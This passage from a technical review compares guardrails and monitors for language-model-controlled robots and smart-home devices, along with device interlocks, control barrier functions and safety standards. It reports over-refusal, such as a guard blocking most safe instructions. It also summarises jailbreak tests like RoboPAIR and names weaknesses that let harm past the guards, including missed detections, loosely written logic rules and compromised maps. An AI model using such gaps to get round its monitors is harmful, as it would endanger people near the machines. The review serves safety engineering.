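On the long tasks, RoboSafe more than tripled the share of safe plans, but almost two thirds of the plans were still unsafe or incomplete. The results also depend heavily on the agent. ProgPrompt, which writes its plans as program code, made safe plans for 14 percent of the long tasks without a guard and 40 percent with RoboSafe. Yin and colleagues reported that ProgPrompt completed 50 percent of them safely without a guard, and 84 percent after they added components from other agents. The two teams used different measures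 and models, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, better planning may help with temporal hazards at least as much as a guard does.

The hardware evidence consists of two demonstrations on a small robot arm. RoboSafe stopped the arm before it could swing a knife around in one and drop a wooden cube onto a person lying below in the other. Two successes are too few to estimate a success rate, and GPT-4o, which also planned the arm's movements, is now several generations old.

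### An independent comparison

In October 2026, a group not involved in RoboSafe published a much less favourable result in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different Wang from AgentSpec's). They attached six guards to the same simulated robot and gave it SafeAgentBench's 300 hazardous instructions, rewritten with five jailbreak methods, and the 300 safe ones.

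With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe again gave the best protection. Harm occurred in 5.75 percent of the attacks, compared with 47.74 percent without a guard. But it also stopped 91 percent of the safe instructions, and the robot completed only 11 percent of the safe tasks, down from 65 percent. The results with a newer planner, DeepSeek-V3.2, show how the guards compare:

| Guard | Attacks that caused harm | Safe instructions stopped |
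|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | – |
| RoboSafe | 15% | 75% |
| EMBGuard, reading the instruction | 17% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the instruction | 18% | 3% |
| RoboGuard | 24% | 3% |
| MADRA, a debate between models | 25% | 6% |
| AgentSpec | 32% | 4% |

With RoboSafe, agents completed 89 percent of safe tasks in its developers' study but 11 percent in Wang and colleagues' study, a gap too large for chance. Wang and colleagues blame the tests that the guard model writes, which they consider too sensitive in harmless situations. They also classify RoboSafe as a text-only guard that works from the simulator's data, whereas its developers had the guard model read a camera image. Wang and colleagues used a different agent as well, which wrote low-level actions directly. Neither study shows which difference matters most, so the 89 percent is best treated as a result for one set-up.

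Llama Guard, a general filter for chatbot conversations, came within three points of RoboSafe's protection score. In this configuration it read only the instruction, before the robot had planned anything, so the result supports the suspicion that much of the danger in these tasks is visible in the wording.

Adding a camera image made both Llama Guard and EMBGuard worse. With GPT-4o as the planner, the share of attacks that EMBGuard let through rose from 33 to 64 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture of an ordinary kitchen dilutes the warning signs in the text. This explanation fits the test, in which the text contained the hazard. A camera might still help a guard when the hazard is an object the text doesn't mention, such as a fork.

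### Rules in formal logic

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which keeps the writing of rules separate from the planner's proposals. The designer supplies a list of the robot's commands and a few general rules in plain language, such as not harming anyone. As the robot explores, its mapping software builds a map of places and objects. The guard model reads the rules and the map, reasons about each rule in turn and writes down what it means in that place.

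It writes in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences. G means "always", F means "eventually", an exclamation mark means "not" and an arrow means "if … then". In one example the map contains a person, a drill and a doorway, and the guard model writes three formulas, shown here with shorter names:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `G(!goto(person))` | The robot must never drive to the person |
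| `G(!inspect(drill))` | It must never inspect the drill, which could be a weapon |
| `G(goto(doorway) -> F(!goto(doorway)))` | If it drives to the doorway, it must eventually do something else, so that it does not block the exit |

Software combines the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of states with a transition for each possible action, and follows the planner's proposal through it one action at a time. A plan that goes to the doorway and on to the desk ends in an accepted state, so the robot may carry it out. If the plan goes from the doorway to the person instead, it does not end in an accepted state, and the software returns the safety rules in place of the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this repair as keeping as close to the user's wishes as safety permits, but their published algorithm returns either the whole plan or only the rules, so one unsafe action causes it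 to discard the safe ones too.

The guard model never reads the user's prompt, which makes it hard to jailbreak. RoboSafe attributes its guard's resistance to jailbreaks to its reliance on observations, but that guard does read the instruction.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard in simulation with 70 harmful prompts in three types of surroundings, with 210 trials for each attack. The prompts included requests to block an emergency exit, collide with a person or find a place to detonate a bomb. RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreak, succeeded in 92.3 percent of trials without the guard and 2.3 percent with it. When the attacking program could also read the guard's map and formulas, its success rate rose to 5.2 percent. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 jailbroken prompts succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it.

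All ten safe tasks succeeded too. With so few tasks, such as finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, the guard had little opportunity to be too strict.

The guard model gave better protection when it reasoned before writing formulas. In one set of simulated buildings, attacks succeeded 4.3 percent of the time with reasoning, 12.8 percent without it, and 25.7 percent when the researchers also made the model's output more random. In the example with the person and the drill, the version without reasoning did not account for the person and banned the doorway altogether.

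RoboGuard did less well in other researchers' tests. With GPT-4o as the planner, Wang and colleagues found that it halved the rate of harm, from 48 to 24 percent. They counted it as intervening in only 18 percent of the attacks, which is too few to explain the 24-point drop, so the count probably leaves out plans that RoboGuard sent back and the planner then changed.

### Contracts for a task

SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), adds a decision about whether the robot should attempt the task at all. A language model first checks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the system's information about the user. For each, it considers physical harm, psychological harm, the robot's limitations and dangerous after-effects, such as a box left on the stairs.

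SafeGate matches each hazard to a template listing the conditions that would prevent it. The researchers wrote these templates with an international standard for personal care robots in mind. Following fixed rules, SafeGate then rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and consults a person if vital information is missing or a hazard has no template. Otherwise, it authorises the task.

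One of the paper's example commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". If the system doesn't know whether the daughter is four or forty, it should ask. If she is an adult, it could authorise the task with a contract along these lines:

| Part of the contract | When it must hold | For the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | At every moment | The cup stays upright |
| Precondition | Before a particular action | The robot has stopped before it hands over the cup |
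| Abort condition | Never | Someone is within half a metre while the robot is moving |

The planner receives these conditions in plain language and writes a plan. Software works through the plan step by step, tracking where everything is, what is hot and how close people are. Z3, a solver that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once, helps check each state against the contract. If repeated repairs fail, SafeGate rejects the task. While the robot works, a monitor checks the same conditions before and after each action and halts the robot if any condition is not met.

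After the halt, the monitor blocks every later action. That is sensible when a robot is about to hit someone, but it is a poor response to a temporal hazard, because a robot halted after lighting the stove can no longer turn it off.

On a benchmark of 230 commands, SafeGate authorised none of the 100 unsafe commands and 92.8 percent of the safe ones. RoboGuard authorised 39 percent of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o with a simple prompt authorised no unsafe commands, but only 52 percent of the safe ones. A system that authorises none of 100 unsafe commands could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 percent.

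SafeGate did much worse when the right response was to ask a question. It asked about only 28 percent of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91 percent for plain GPT-4o. Obi and colleagues call this selective and say SafeGate resolved many of the remaining commands by reasoning, although they also say its deferrals need further work. But the benchmark labels these commands, including the one about the daughter with the coffee, as needing more information.

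In 30 further simulated scenarios, all hazardous, SafeGate authorised no commands and RoboGuard authorised 28. A system that refused every command would also have scored perfectly on these scenarios. The 230 commands tested only the first three stages, up to the decision to authorise. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts and the monitor on a real robot but reported no figures, so there is little evidence of how much the solver adds.

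### Where each design can go wrong

A semantic guardrail has to decide on a rule, identify what is in the scene and determine whether the action breaks the rule. ThinkSafe uses one model to do all three and give a single verdict, so it is hard to tell which step failed after a mistake. The other designs leave the last step to ordinary software, which does it reliably. For example, when RoboGuard's reasoning was switched off, the extra failures came from worse formulas, which the software enforced correctly.

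The software enforces the rules it is given, even if they are wrong. For example, the guard model's explanation of RoboGuard's doorway formula was that the robot must leave the doorway immediately, but the formula uses F, which means "eventually". A plan that kept the robot in the doorway for fifty steps before moving on would pass. The notation has an operator for "at the next step", but the model didn't use it. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantee is only as good as the match between the formulas and what the designer meant.

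Writing rules in advance gives people a chance to find such errors. An engineer can read a template in SafeGate's library once and correct it for every future task. RoboSafe generates new tests for each action, and RoboGuard generates new formulas for each map. This lets them handle situations that no engineer foresaw, but nobody reviews these tests or formulas before the robot acts on them.

Errors about the scene are harder to find by reading the rules, because the rules themselves can be correct. "No metal in the microwave" fails if the guard model mistakes a steel bowl for a ceramic one. RoboGuard has no formula about a person until the mapping software adds that person to the map. In one real-world trial, a robot was ordered to find someone and collide with them. It started with an empty map and no relevant rule, and RoboGuard blocked the collision once the robot had detected a person.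 If the detector had missed the person, RoboGuard would have had no rule against the collision.

### Tests that require reading the scene

Two studies from 2026 tested guards on hazards that the instruction does not reveal. In *EMBGuard*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) took 329 photographs in homes and laboratories and paired each with an action. One hazard is a power strip directly below a plant on a windowsill. Watering the plant is risky, but moving the power strip is safe, and so is watering the plant once the strip is gone. A guard that reacts only to power strips, or only to watering, will misjudge some of these actions.

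The models did little better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 58.4 percent of the pairs correctly and GPT-5.1 judged 55.8 percent correctly. On a balanced sample, people scored 85.6 percent and GPT-5.1 scored 55.5 percent. People disagreed with the labels about one time in seven, so some cases are probably matters of opinion. That explains only part of the models' low scores.

Most of Gemini's errors were false alarms. It labelled 83 percent of the harmless pairs as risky. In a separate test on plans for a simulated robot, it caught 88 percent of the risky steps, but only about 22 percent of its warnings were correct. Choi and colleagues also found that the models flagged dangers that are easy to see, such as fire and sharp edges, more often than crushing and contamination.

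Their own guard, EMBGuard, is a small model that they trained on 15,100 pairs of actions and computer-generated pictures. It raised fewer false alarms and ran in under a second, but its accuracy on the photographs was 54.3 percent at best. These results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may interpret a kitchen scene far better. Neither this study nor Wang and colleagues' comparison includes a general-purpose guard or planner released in 2026.

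An alarm also has to identify the right danger if the robot is to fix it. Choi and colleagues gave planners the guard's description of a hazard and asked for a remedy. When the description was correct, 90 percent of the remedies matched the ones people had chosen. The share fell to 59 percent when the description gave the wrong hazard, and to 28 percent when it also gave the wrong type of risk. In one case, a pan with an overhanging handle was described as a fire risk, and the resulting response left the handle where it was.

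Guiding a model to the relevant objects may help it judge risk. In *HomeGuard*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models have learned that metal is dangerous in a microwave, but either fail to find it in a cluttered picture or treat every microwave as dangerous. Their guard first draws a box around the object the robot will handle, then draws boxes around anything nearby that could make the action unsafe, and only then judges the risk. Training rewarded accurate boxes as well as correct verdicts.

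Lu and colleagues trained it on altered photographs of real rooms, often in pairs that differ only in the hazard, such as a metal bowl and a ceramic bowl in the same microwave. They report that it identified risks about 31 and 42 percent more accurately than the two models it started from, and raised fewer false alarms. The robot's motion planner also uses the boxes to determine which areas to avoid. This seems more promising than asking a general model whether a picture looks safe, although the gains are measured against fairly small models.

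### What the guard has no way of knowing

Reasoning cannot reveal a fork inside a closed microwave. SafeAgentBench deliberately hides the contents of closed containers from its robots, as they would be hidden in a real kitchen. Choi and colleagues name a lit stove outside the camera's view as a hazard their guard would miss. The robot could open the microwave and look, but something has to prompt it to. A prerequisite such as "check the microwave before starting it" would do this even when nobody suspects a fork, but it would add a step every time.

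A guard also depends on accurate sensors. If a faulty thermometer reports 17 degrees in a room that has reached 30, turning up the heater looks reasonable. A misplaced object on the map can mislead a guard in the same way, and Ravichandran and colleagues warn that a badly compromised map would lead RoboGuard to generate the wrong rules. An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. In their survey, Liu and colleagues found that researchers have paid comparatively little attention to protecting a robot's record of the state of the world. A second, independent sensor can expose some false readings that would go undetected if another checker reviewed only the original reading.

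When SafeGate's model identifies a danger that has no template, the system stops and prompts the user to write one. But if the model misses the danger, no rule applies and the gate authorises the task by default. RoboSafe has a similar weakness because it writes tests only for dangers that its guard model identifies with the help of three past cases.

The towel over the bedroom heater combines several of these problems. A capable vision-language model would probably recognise the danger in a clear photograph, but the heater has no camera. To let the guard check for a towel, the resident would have to put a camera in the bedroom and let a model examine its pictures whenever the heating comes on, which many people would reasonably refuse.

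## Limits enforced by the device itself

A thermal cut-out inside a bedroom heater might catch a hazard that a guard model without a camera would miss, such as a towel over the heater. The towel traps hot air, which heats a metal strip in the cut-out and causes it to break the circuit. The cut-out doesn't have to detect the towel or check the language model's commands, because it responds directly to the heat that could start a fire.

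The software layers mostly judge commands and plans, but whether anyone gets hurt depends on physical quantities at the moment of action, such as a surface's temperature, a gripper's force, or an arm's speed and distance from a person. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that no single check can cover all of this, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Software can compare a plan with the user's intent before the robot has looked at the room, but even an excellent guard model can only predict the robot's path and speed before it moves.

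### How the common limits work

An interlock blocks an action unless some condition holds. In a microwave oven, the current for the heating circuit passes through switches in the door, so opening the door cuts the power no matter what the agent has ordered. Many ovens also have a switch that blows a fuse if the others stick. None of these switches stops the oven from running with a fork inside if the door is closed.

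A thermal cut-out is often a bimetal strip, made of two metals that expand by different amounts. Heat bends the strip until it pulls two contacts apart. Some cut-outs reset themselves as they cool, so a covered heater could switch on and off for hours. Others stay open until a person presses a button. If the cut-out has its own contacts in the circuit, it also stops a heater whose main switch has stuck closed. A towel over the end of the casing farthest from the cut-out may still scorch before the strip gets hot.

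For moving machines, the main limits are on speed and force. A moving arm's energy rises with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the collision energy to a quarter. A controller can limit force by measuring how hard each motor is working and stopping the arm when it meets unexpected resistance. Such a limit might have prevented the chess robot from breaking the child's finger.

A watchdog timer is a countdown that the device's program has to keep resetting. If the program hangs, the countdown runs out, and the timer restarts the chip or cuts power to the actuator. A similar timer can monitor the connection and stop a robot that has received no new command for half a second. This would help in the case Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, where a robot loses its wireless link and repeats its last action. It would not stop a robot whose planner sends wrong commands on time.

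A simple off-timer guards against some omissions. For example, a heater with a four-hour timer switches off even if the resident and the agent both fail to turn it off.

An emergency stop lets a person halt the machine directly. The European Union's new machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the stop to stay in force until someone deliberately releases it. Releasing it may permit a restart but must not cause one. This matters when an agent controls the machine, because agents often retry failed commands. The Regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, which is sensible because a stop works only if someone notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

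### Independence from the model

A device limit protects against a mistaken or hijacked model only if the model cannot influence it. The limit therefore needs its own sensor. If the heater's cut-out relied on the room thermometer that the planner reads, one faulty thermometer would give both the wrong temperature.

The device's limit also needs its own logic, in a separate circuit or at least a separate program, so that a crash in the main software does not disable it. DCP's guide advises makers to repeat the range check on the device, which only partly meets this need. The repeated check rejects a faulty bridge's request for 72 degrees, but it tests the requested number, not the heater's temperature.

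Finally, no command must be able to switch the limit off or raise it. Makers can easily break this rule by accident, for example with a service mode that the agent can reach. If the limit is set in software, an agent that can install updates on the device might also be able to replace it.

Julio's *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation* describes a home-made system that follows these principles. The developer has run it on a small mobile robot, a television and a robot vacuum. One part compares each proposed action with limits that the installer has declared. Another reads only live sensor data and locks the device when a measurement crosses a threshold. Neither the model nor the rest of the software can override it. The device's own safety function, such as a certified emergency stop, continues to work underneath both parts.

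Another developer replied that rewording an instruction had pushed a robot outside its safe range in 44 of 50 matched pairs, although the instructions never looked unsafe. This is a forum comment without a published method, but it supports checking the action as well as the text. The same developer's safety test also flagged about 4 percent of harmless episodes. Julio expects a sensor threshold to produce fewer false stops but concedes that dust, glare and reflective surfaces can still cause them.

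### A speed limit that tightens near a wall

A fixed speed limit that is safe beside a wall is needlessly slow in an open hall. A control barrier function adjusts the limit continuously. It combines a formula for how far a machine is from danger with a rule for how quickly that distance may shrink.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and has to stay at least half a metre away from it. Let *h* be the distance left beyond that margin, so *h* is zero when the robot reaches the margin. The rule is:

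```
rate of change of h  ≥  −α·h
```

Driving towards the wall at speed *v* shrinks *h* at the rate *v*, so the rule becomes a speed limit:

```
v  ≤  α·h
```

The constant α determines how late and how hard the robot brakes. If α is 2 per second and *h* is 0.3 metres, the limit is 0.6 metres per second. When the planner commands 1 metre per second, the filter cuts the speed to 0.6. Commands to move at 0.4 or to back away pass unchanged.

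If the robot keeps driving at the highest permitted speed, the limit falls as it approaches:

| Time | Distance beyond the margin (*h*) | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.30 m | 0.60 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.11 m | 0.22 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.04 m | 0.08 m/s |

In theory, *h* keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so a robot that starts outside the margin stays outside it. For a robot with many joints, software typically solves a small optimisation problem many times a second to find the permitted movement closest to the requested one. Bensalem and colleagues note that this approach intervenes as little as possible, but that its guarantees weaken when assumptions about the environment fail.

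The wall example makes several such assumptions, the first being that the sensor is accurate. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 0.2 metres, the robot ends up 0.2 metres inside the margin but still 0.3 metres from the wall. Designers include a margin to allow for such errors. If the sensor misses a glass wall entirely, the filter has no distance to use.

The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. If a person walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, *h* shrinks even when the robot has stopped. With *h* at 0.3 metres, the permitted speed is 0.6 − 1, or −0.4 metres per second, so the robot would have to back away, which it may not have room to do.

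The robot must also be able to brake as quickly as the formula requires. Suppose it comes round a corner at 1 metre per second and first detects the wall when *h* is 0.3 metres. The formula requires its speed to drop immediately to 0.6 metres per second, but no real machine can do that. If the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second, it needs half a metre to stop and ends up 0.2 metres inside the margin. A designer can choose a lower α, so that the robot slows down earlier, or limit its speed near blind corners.

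The filter is a device limit when it runs on the robot's own controller with its own distance sensor. It is less independent if it runs on the same server as the planner, because a crash or an intruder could disable both. A barrier function also has no information about why the robot is moving, which is one reason to combine it with language-model review, as the SAFER system does.

### What safety standards require

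Engineers call this field functional safety. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Egawa and Mariani (2022) quote the central definition from IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems: a safety function aims to achieve or maintain a safe state. For the heater, that state would usually be off. The standard also sets integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail.

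The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. A draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), clarifies how the standard applies to AI. The 61508 Association expects the final version in early 2027. According to the scope on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the draft divides AI software into three classes. It covers the first class, but covers the second only in combination with extra requirements from another specification. For the third, it covers only the hardware that runs the software. The scope does not state which class a language model belongs to.

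The other specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is also unfinished. One of its parts was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. For now, a designer can avoid much of this uncertainty by letting a language model issue ordinary commands and building the safety function without AI. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this arrangement.

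The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218-1, updated in 2025 as *Robotics — Safety requirements*. It covers emergency stops, protection from unexpected starts, speed-limit monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. For robots that work near people, it also covers limits on power and force, and monitoring of the robot's distance from people. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011.

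The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application can be shown to be safe for collaboration. An arm that presses gently enough to be safe with a rubber gripper can still injure someone when it holds a knife. Safety is harder to show when an agent can choose its own tools and tasks, because the installer's safety assessment covered only particular ones.

ISO 10218-1 applies to workplaces that are closed to the public. It excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and service robots that the public can approach, so it would not cover a robot helping in a kitchen and probably would not cover one delivering medicine in a hospital corridor.

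The EU's machinery law is broader and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to design control systems so that hardware faults, logic errors and foreseeable attacks do not lead to hazardous situations. Neither connecting a remote device nor losing a wireless connection may create a hazard. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operator may later change the settings in a way that could be hazardous. These duties apply whether the commands come from a person, an ordinary program or a language model.

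Autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must also stay within their defined task and movement space. It is unclear whether this rule covers a machine that takes orders from a language model with fixed weights. The law requires special assessment procedures if machine learning performs the safety function itself and its behaviour can evolve.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 amendment, clarifies that an AI system performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, automation or user assistance do not count, even inside a regulated machine. The definition would therefore probably exclude a planner that warms a workshop and include a guard model sold to prevent injuries. The provider determines the intended purpose, so it has some room to choose a description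 that suits it.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's general AI law and into the machinery rules. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, which must apply by August 2028.

Most smart-home devices fall outside the machinery law, which excludes household appliances covered by the EU's laws on low-voltage electrical products and radio equipment.

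### Official guidance on language models

The most direct official advice comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber agency and partners in five other countries. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as those that run power stations, water works, or door access and fire control in buildings.

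The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. In their overview of typical uses, they place language models in the business network, where they might analyse exported data, and simpler predictive models closer to the machines.

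CISA and its partners do not rule out AI control, but they advise operators to limit active control without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, with set thresholds for switching over. They recommend that staff practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses.

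This guidance is voluntary and addresses critical infrastructure, not homes. Models have improved since December 2025, so its judgement about their reliability may become outdated, but its advice on fallbacks would be useful even with a much better model. The guidance implies that a semantic guardrail can be an additional check but should not be the safety function that people's lives depend on.

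### When stopping is not safe

A device limit needs a safe state to return to, and some devices do not have a simple one:

| Device | Obvious safe state | When it causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| Bedroom heater | Off | A frail person is in bed on a freezing night |
| Front-door lock | Locked | People need to escape from a fire |
| Robot arm holding a load | Motors off | The load falls on someone |
| Drone in flight | Motors off | It falls on whatever is below |

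Good design solves some of these cases. The lock can have an inside handle that always opens it mechanically. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, notes that a robot's normal stop should not release the load unintentionally, so the arm needs brakes and a gripper that holds without power. When the agent fails, the heater can fall back on an ordinary thermostat set to 16 degrees, with the thermal cut-out still in place. But for each solution, someone has to think about the particular device and the people around it.

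Other hazards have little to do with force or heat. A lock can limit the force on its bolt, but it cannot determine whether the person outside should come in. In Nassi and colleagues' calendar attack, a sensor could have stopped the window motors from crushing a hand, but a burglar could still have entered through the open window. A limit may also protect the device rather than the people using it. A boiler's cut-out is typically set to stop the boiler from overheating, and that temperature is well above the one at which tap water scalds a child.

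Some hardware has no suitable limit. A hobbyist's circuit that switches a heater on and off has only the protection its builder adds, and DCP, which keeps devices simple, leaves that work to the builder. A smart plug may cut the power if the current is too high, but an old heater under a towel can overheat while drawing a normal current, and the plug will keep supplying power unless the heater has its own cut-out.

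## The order of the layers and the time each one needs

A range check stops a bad command before it reaches the heater, while a thermal cut-out acts only once the heater is too hot. The other layers act between these two points or after them. Their timing matters as much as their accuracy, because a detector that correctly identifies a burglary ten seconds after the door has opened is too late to keep the burglar out.

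Yang lists the layers as structural, behavioural and semantic, and expects each to catch what the previous one missed. The list comes from a short passage on related work, and Yang did not build or test the combination. The division is reasonable, but Yang's example systems act in a different order.

DCP's bridge and RoboSafe's guard both check a command before the device carries it out, while AegisMCP scores it afterwards. With an authorisation gate added, an unlock command would pass through the layers like this:

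1. The structural check and the authorisation gate accept or refuse it.
2. The semantic guardrail judges it against the scene and recent steps.
3. The lock carries it out, within its own limits.
4. The behavioural detector scores it and may raise an alert.

The semantic guardrail therefore can't catch what the detector missed on the same command, because the detector hasn't scored that command when the guardrail checks it. An alert from the detector could help the guardrail check the next command if the software added the alert to the guard model's input, but RoboSafe's design has no input for alerts.

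Running the structural check first saves time and money, since a call that fails it never needs a guard model. But a fast check should run again after the guard model. If the guard model takes several seconds, someone may have walked in front of the robot. The guard can also change the plan, as when RoboSafe inserts a command to turn off the stove, and the inserted command needs a structural check too.

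### What the reported times include

DCP's checks added almost no delay when Yang timed commands to a small circuit board over a USB cable. The median round trip took 15.60 milliseconds with the checks and 15.59 with a plain message format that had none. Most of that time went to the cable and the computer's scheduling. Without a physical device, encoding and decoding took 0.02 milliseconds. These figures do not include the planner's response time.

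*RoboSafe* reports a combined verification and execution time of 0.15 seconds per action with the guard and 0.13 seconds without it, but does not state whether the guarded time includes the guard model's response. It almost certainly doesn't, because Gemini 2.5 Flash would then have only 0.02 seconds to examine a picture and write its tests.

The same comparison lists 0.16 seconds for GuardAgent, another guard that uses a language model to reason about each action. But *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured averages of 5.3 to 7.0 seconds per GuardAgent call on four sets of digital tasks. RoboSafe's 0.15 seconds is therefore probably the time needed to run finished tests and carry out the action. A designer should also allow for a full model response, which could take seconds.

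AegisMCP collects events for ten seconds, then waits two more for late arrivals before analysing them. A call therefore waits about 12 seconds if it comes at the start of a batch and about 2 if it comes at the end, or about 7 on average. The abstract claims alerts in under a second, and Yang repeats this, but the claim holds only for the calculation, in which the neural network takes about 0.69 milliseconds or less for 95 percent of batches. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge in their evaluation that batching causes most of the delay, and they aim to deliver 95 percent of alerts within 30 seconds.

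| System | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DCP | 15.6 ms | A command to the device and the reply, including checks |
| DreamGuard | 25 ms | One call to the guard, on a data-centre processor |
| RoboSafe | 0.15 s | Checking and carrying out an action, probably without the guard model's response |
| GuardAgent | 5.3–7.0 s | One call to the guard, including its language model |
| AegisMCP | 2–12 s | The wait before scoring, calculated from its settings |

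### Which actions can wait

A check can safely run alongside an action only if there is enough time to stop the action afterwards:

```
time to check + time to stop  <  time until harm
```

A heater under a towel usually takes minutes to become dangerous, so an alert after 12 seconds would be early enough if something then switched the heater off. The check on a command to unlock a door has to finish before the door unlocks, because a burglar may already be inside if the door is locked again 12 seconds later. A guest can usually wait a few seconds for the check to finish.

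Safety checks that run while a robot is moving must be fast. An arm travelling at half a metre per second moves three metres during a six-second check, but little more than a centimetre during a 25-millisecond one. A language model can review the arm's plan before it starts, but only a fast controller can react in time during the movement. The same applies to steering a car, where it is dangerous to do nothing while waiting for a model's output.

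Commands that stop something should rarely have to wait. If a pan is burning, "turn off the stove" should not wait six seconds for a guard model to check it. But switching off a siren helps a burglar, so designers have to exempt specific operations on specific devices rather than every "off" command.

Delays also add up over a task. A six-second check on each of 20 steps adds two minutes, and a resident who has to wait that much longer for a tidy kitchen may well turn the checks off.

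### Estimating the chance of reaching an unsafe state

Predictive monitors are designed to gain time by detecting a dangerous course of action before its last step. Pro2Guard (2025), later renamed ProbGuard, does this with a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. It learns the chain from records of earlier runs and uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state.

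Suppose a home has two ordinary states at night, "siren on" and "siren off", and one unsafe state, "siren off and door unlocked". In this made-up example, the agent silences the siren in 5 percent of sessions that start with it on. Once the siren is off, the agent unlocks the door 10 percent of the time and turns the siren back on 30 percent of the time. Otherwise the session ends safely. If *p* is the probability of eventually reaching the unsafe state, then:

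```
p(siren on)  = 0.05 · p(siren off)
p(siren off) = 0.10 + 0.30 · p(siren on)
```

Solving the two equations gives about 0.5 percent with the siren on and 10.2 percent with it off. A monitor with a 5 percent threshold would intervene as soon as the agent silenced the siren, before any unlock command.

If the system in this example intervened early, at a risk of 10 percent, about nine in ten interventions would interrupt a session that was going to end safely.

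The estimate also depends on the choice of states. Lin and colleagues point out that Pro2Guard's states are hand-crafted. If the state descriptions omit the siren, the chain treats an unlock command the same way whether the siren is on or off. Another problem is that simple counting would give a probability of zero to any sequence that never occurred in the records.

### Intervening before the first hazardous step

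DreamGuard uses a small neural network instead of hand-crafted states. The network keeps a summary of the run in a fixed number of values, so the work per step doesn't grow as the run gets longer. For each proposed action, it predicts the next summary and computes two scores. One estimates whether the action itself would cause harm, and the other whether the run is heading towards harm.

For the second score, the training target is 1 for the hazardous step and the step before it, about 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. The network therefore learns to give stronger warnings as the hazard gets closer. The guard combines the scores over time and then allows, holds or blocks the action. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using only safe runs, so they could choose how often a safe run would trigger an intervention.

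The paper measures timing mainly by the share of unsafe runs in which the guard intervened before the first hazardous step. On SafetyDrift, a set of multi-step tasks used for training, the guard did so in 96.3 percent of the unsafe runs held back for testing. On ASSE-Security, which has more immediate hazards such as credential abuse and injected instructions, the share was 34.8 percent.

The higher figure comes from a very small test. The reported rates are consistent with catching 26 of 27 unsafe runs and raising one false alarm in 27 safe ones. Most of the competing guards' timing figures are consistent with a total of 31 runs, so the comparison may not use the same runs for every guard.

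The lower figure understates how often DreamGuard intervenes in time. DreamGuard checks actions before they run, so an intervention at the hazardous step itself is still in time, but this measure doesn't count it. On ASSE-Security, the guard intervened at some point in 77.2 percent of the unsafe runs, but this figure overstates timely interventions because it includes those that came too late.

A guard can also score well on this measure by interrupting almost everything. When Lin and colleagues skipped the first stage of training, the share of early interventions on ASSE-Security rose from 34.8 to 63.0 percent, but the guard also interrupted 92 percent of safe runs. Early intervention is useful only if the false-positive rate is low. The complete DreamGuard had a false-positive rate of 9.8 percent on these tasks.

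They also report how many steps in advance the guard acted, supposedly averaged over successful early interventions. Such an average can't be below one step, yet the figure for ASSE-Security is 0.61. They probably counted the other runs as zero, in which case the successful interventions came about 1.75 steps early on average.

In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, the safety rate on 48 unsafe tasks rose from 19 percent without a guard to 73 percent with DreamGuard. The agent completed 90 percent of 52 harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 94 percent without it. These results are encouraging, but all the tasks were digital, and DreamGuard took 25 milliseconds to respond on an Nvidia H100, a processor far more powerful than a typical home computer.

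### Keeping a way out

A warning helps only if the system can still do something safe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained a guardrail called ReGuard to detect danger and steer away from it. They borrowed the idea from control theory, in which a safety filter replaces any proposed action that would leave no safe way to continue.

In their main test, a simulated car has to pass obstacles without leaving the road. A small language model reads a text description of the car's position and the distances around it. It learns to estimate this value:

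```
value = the largest "smallest distance" that any way of driving can achieve
```

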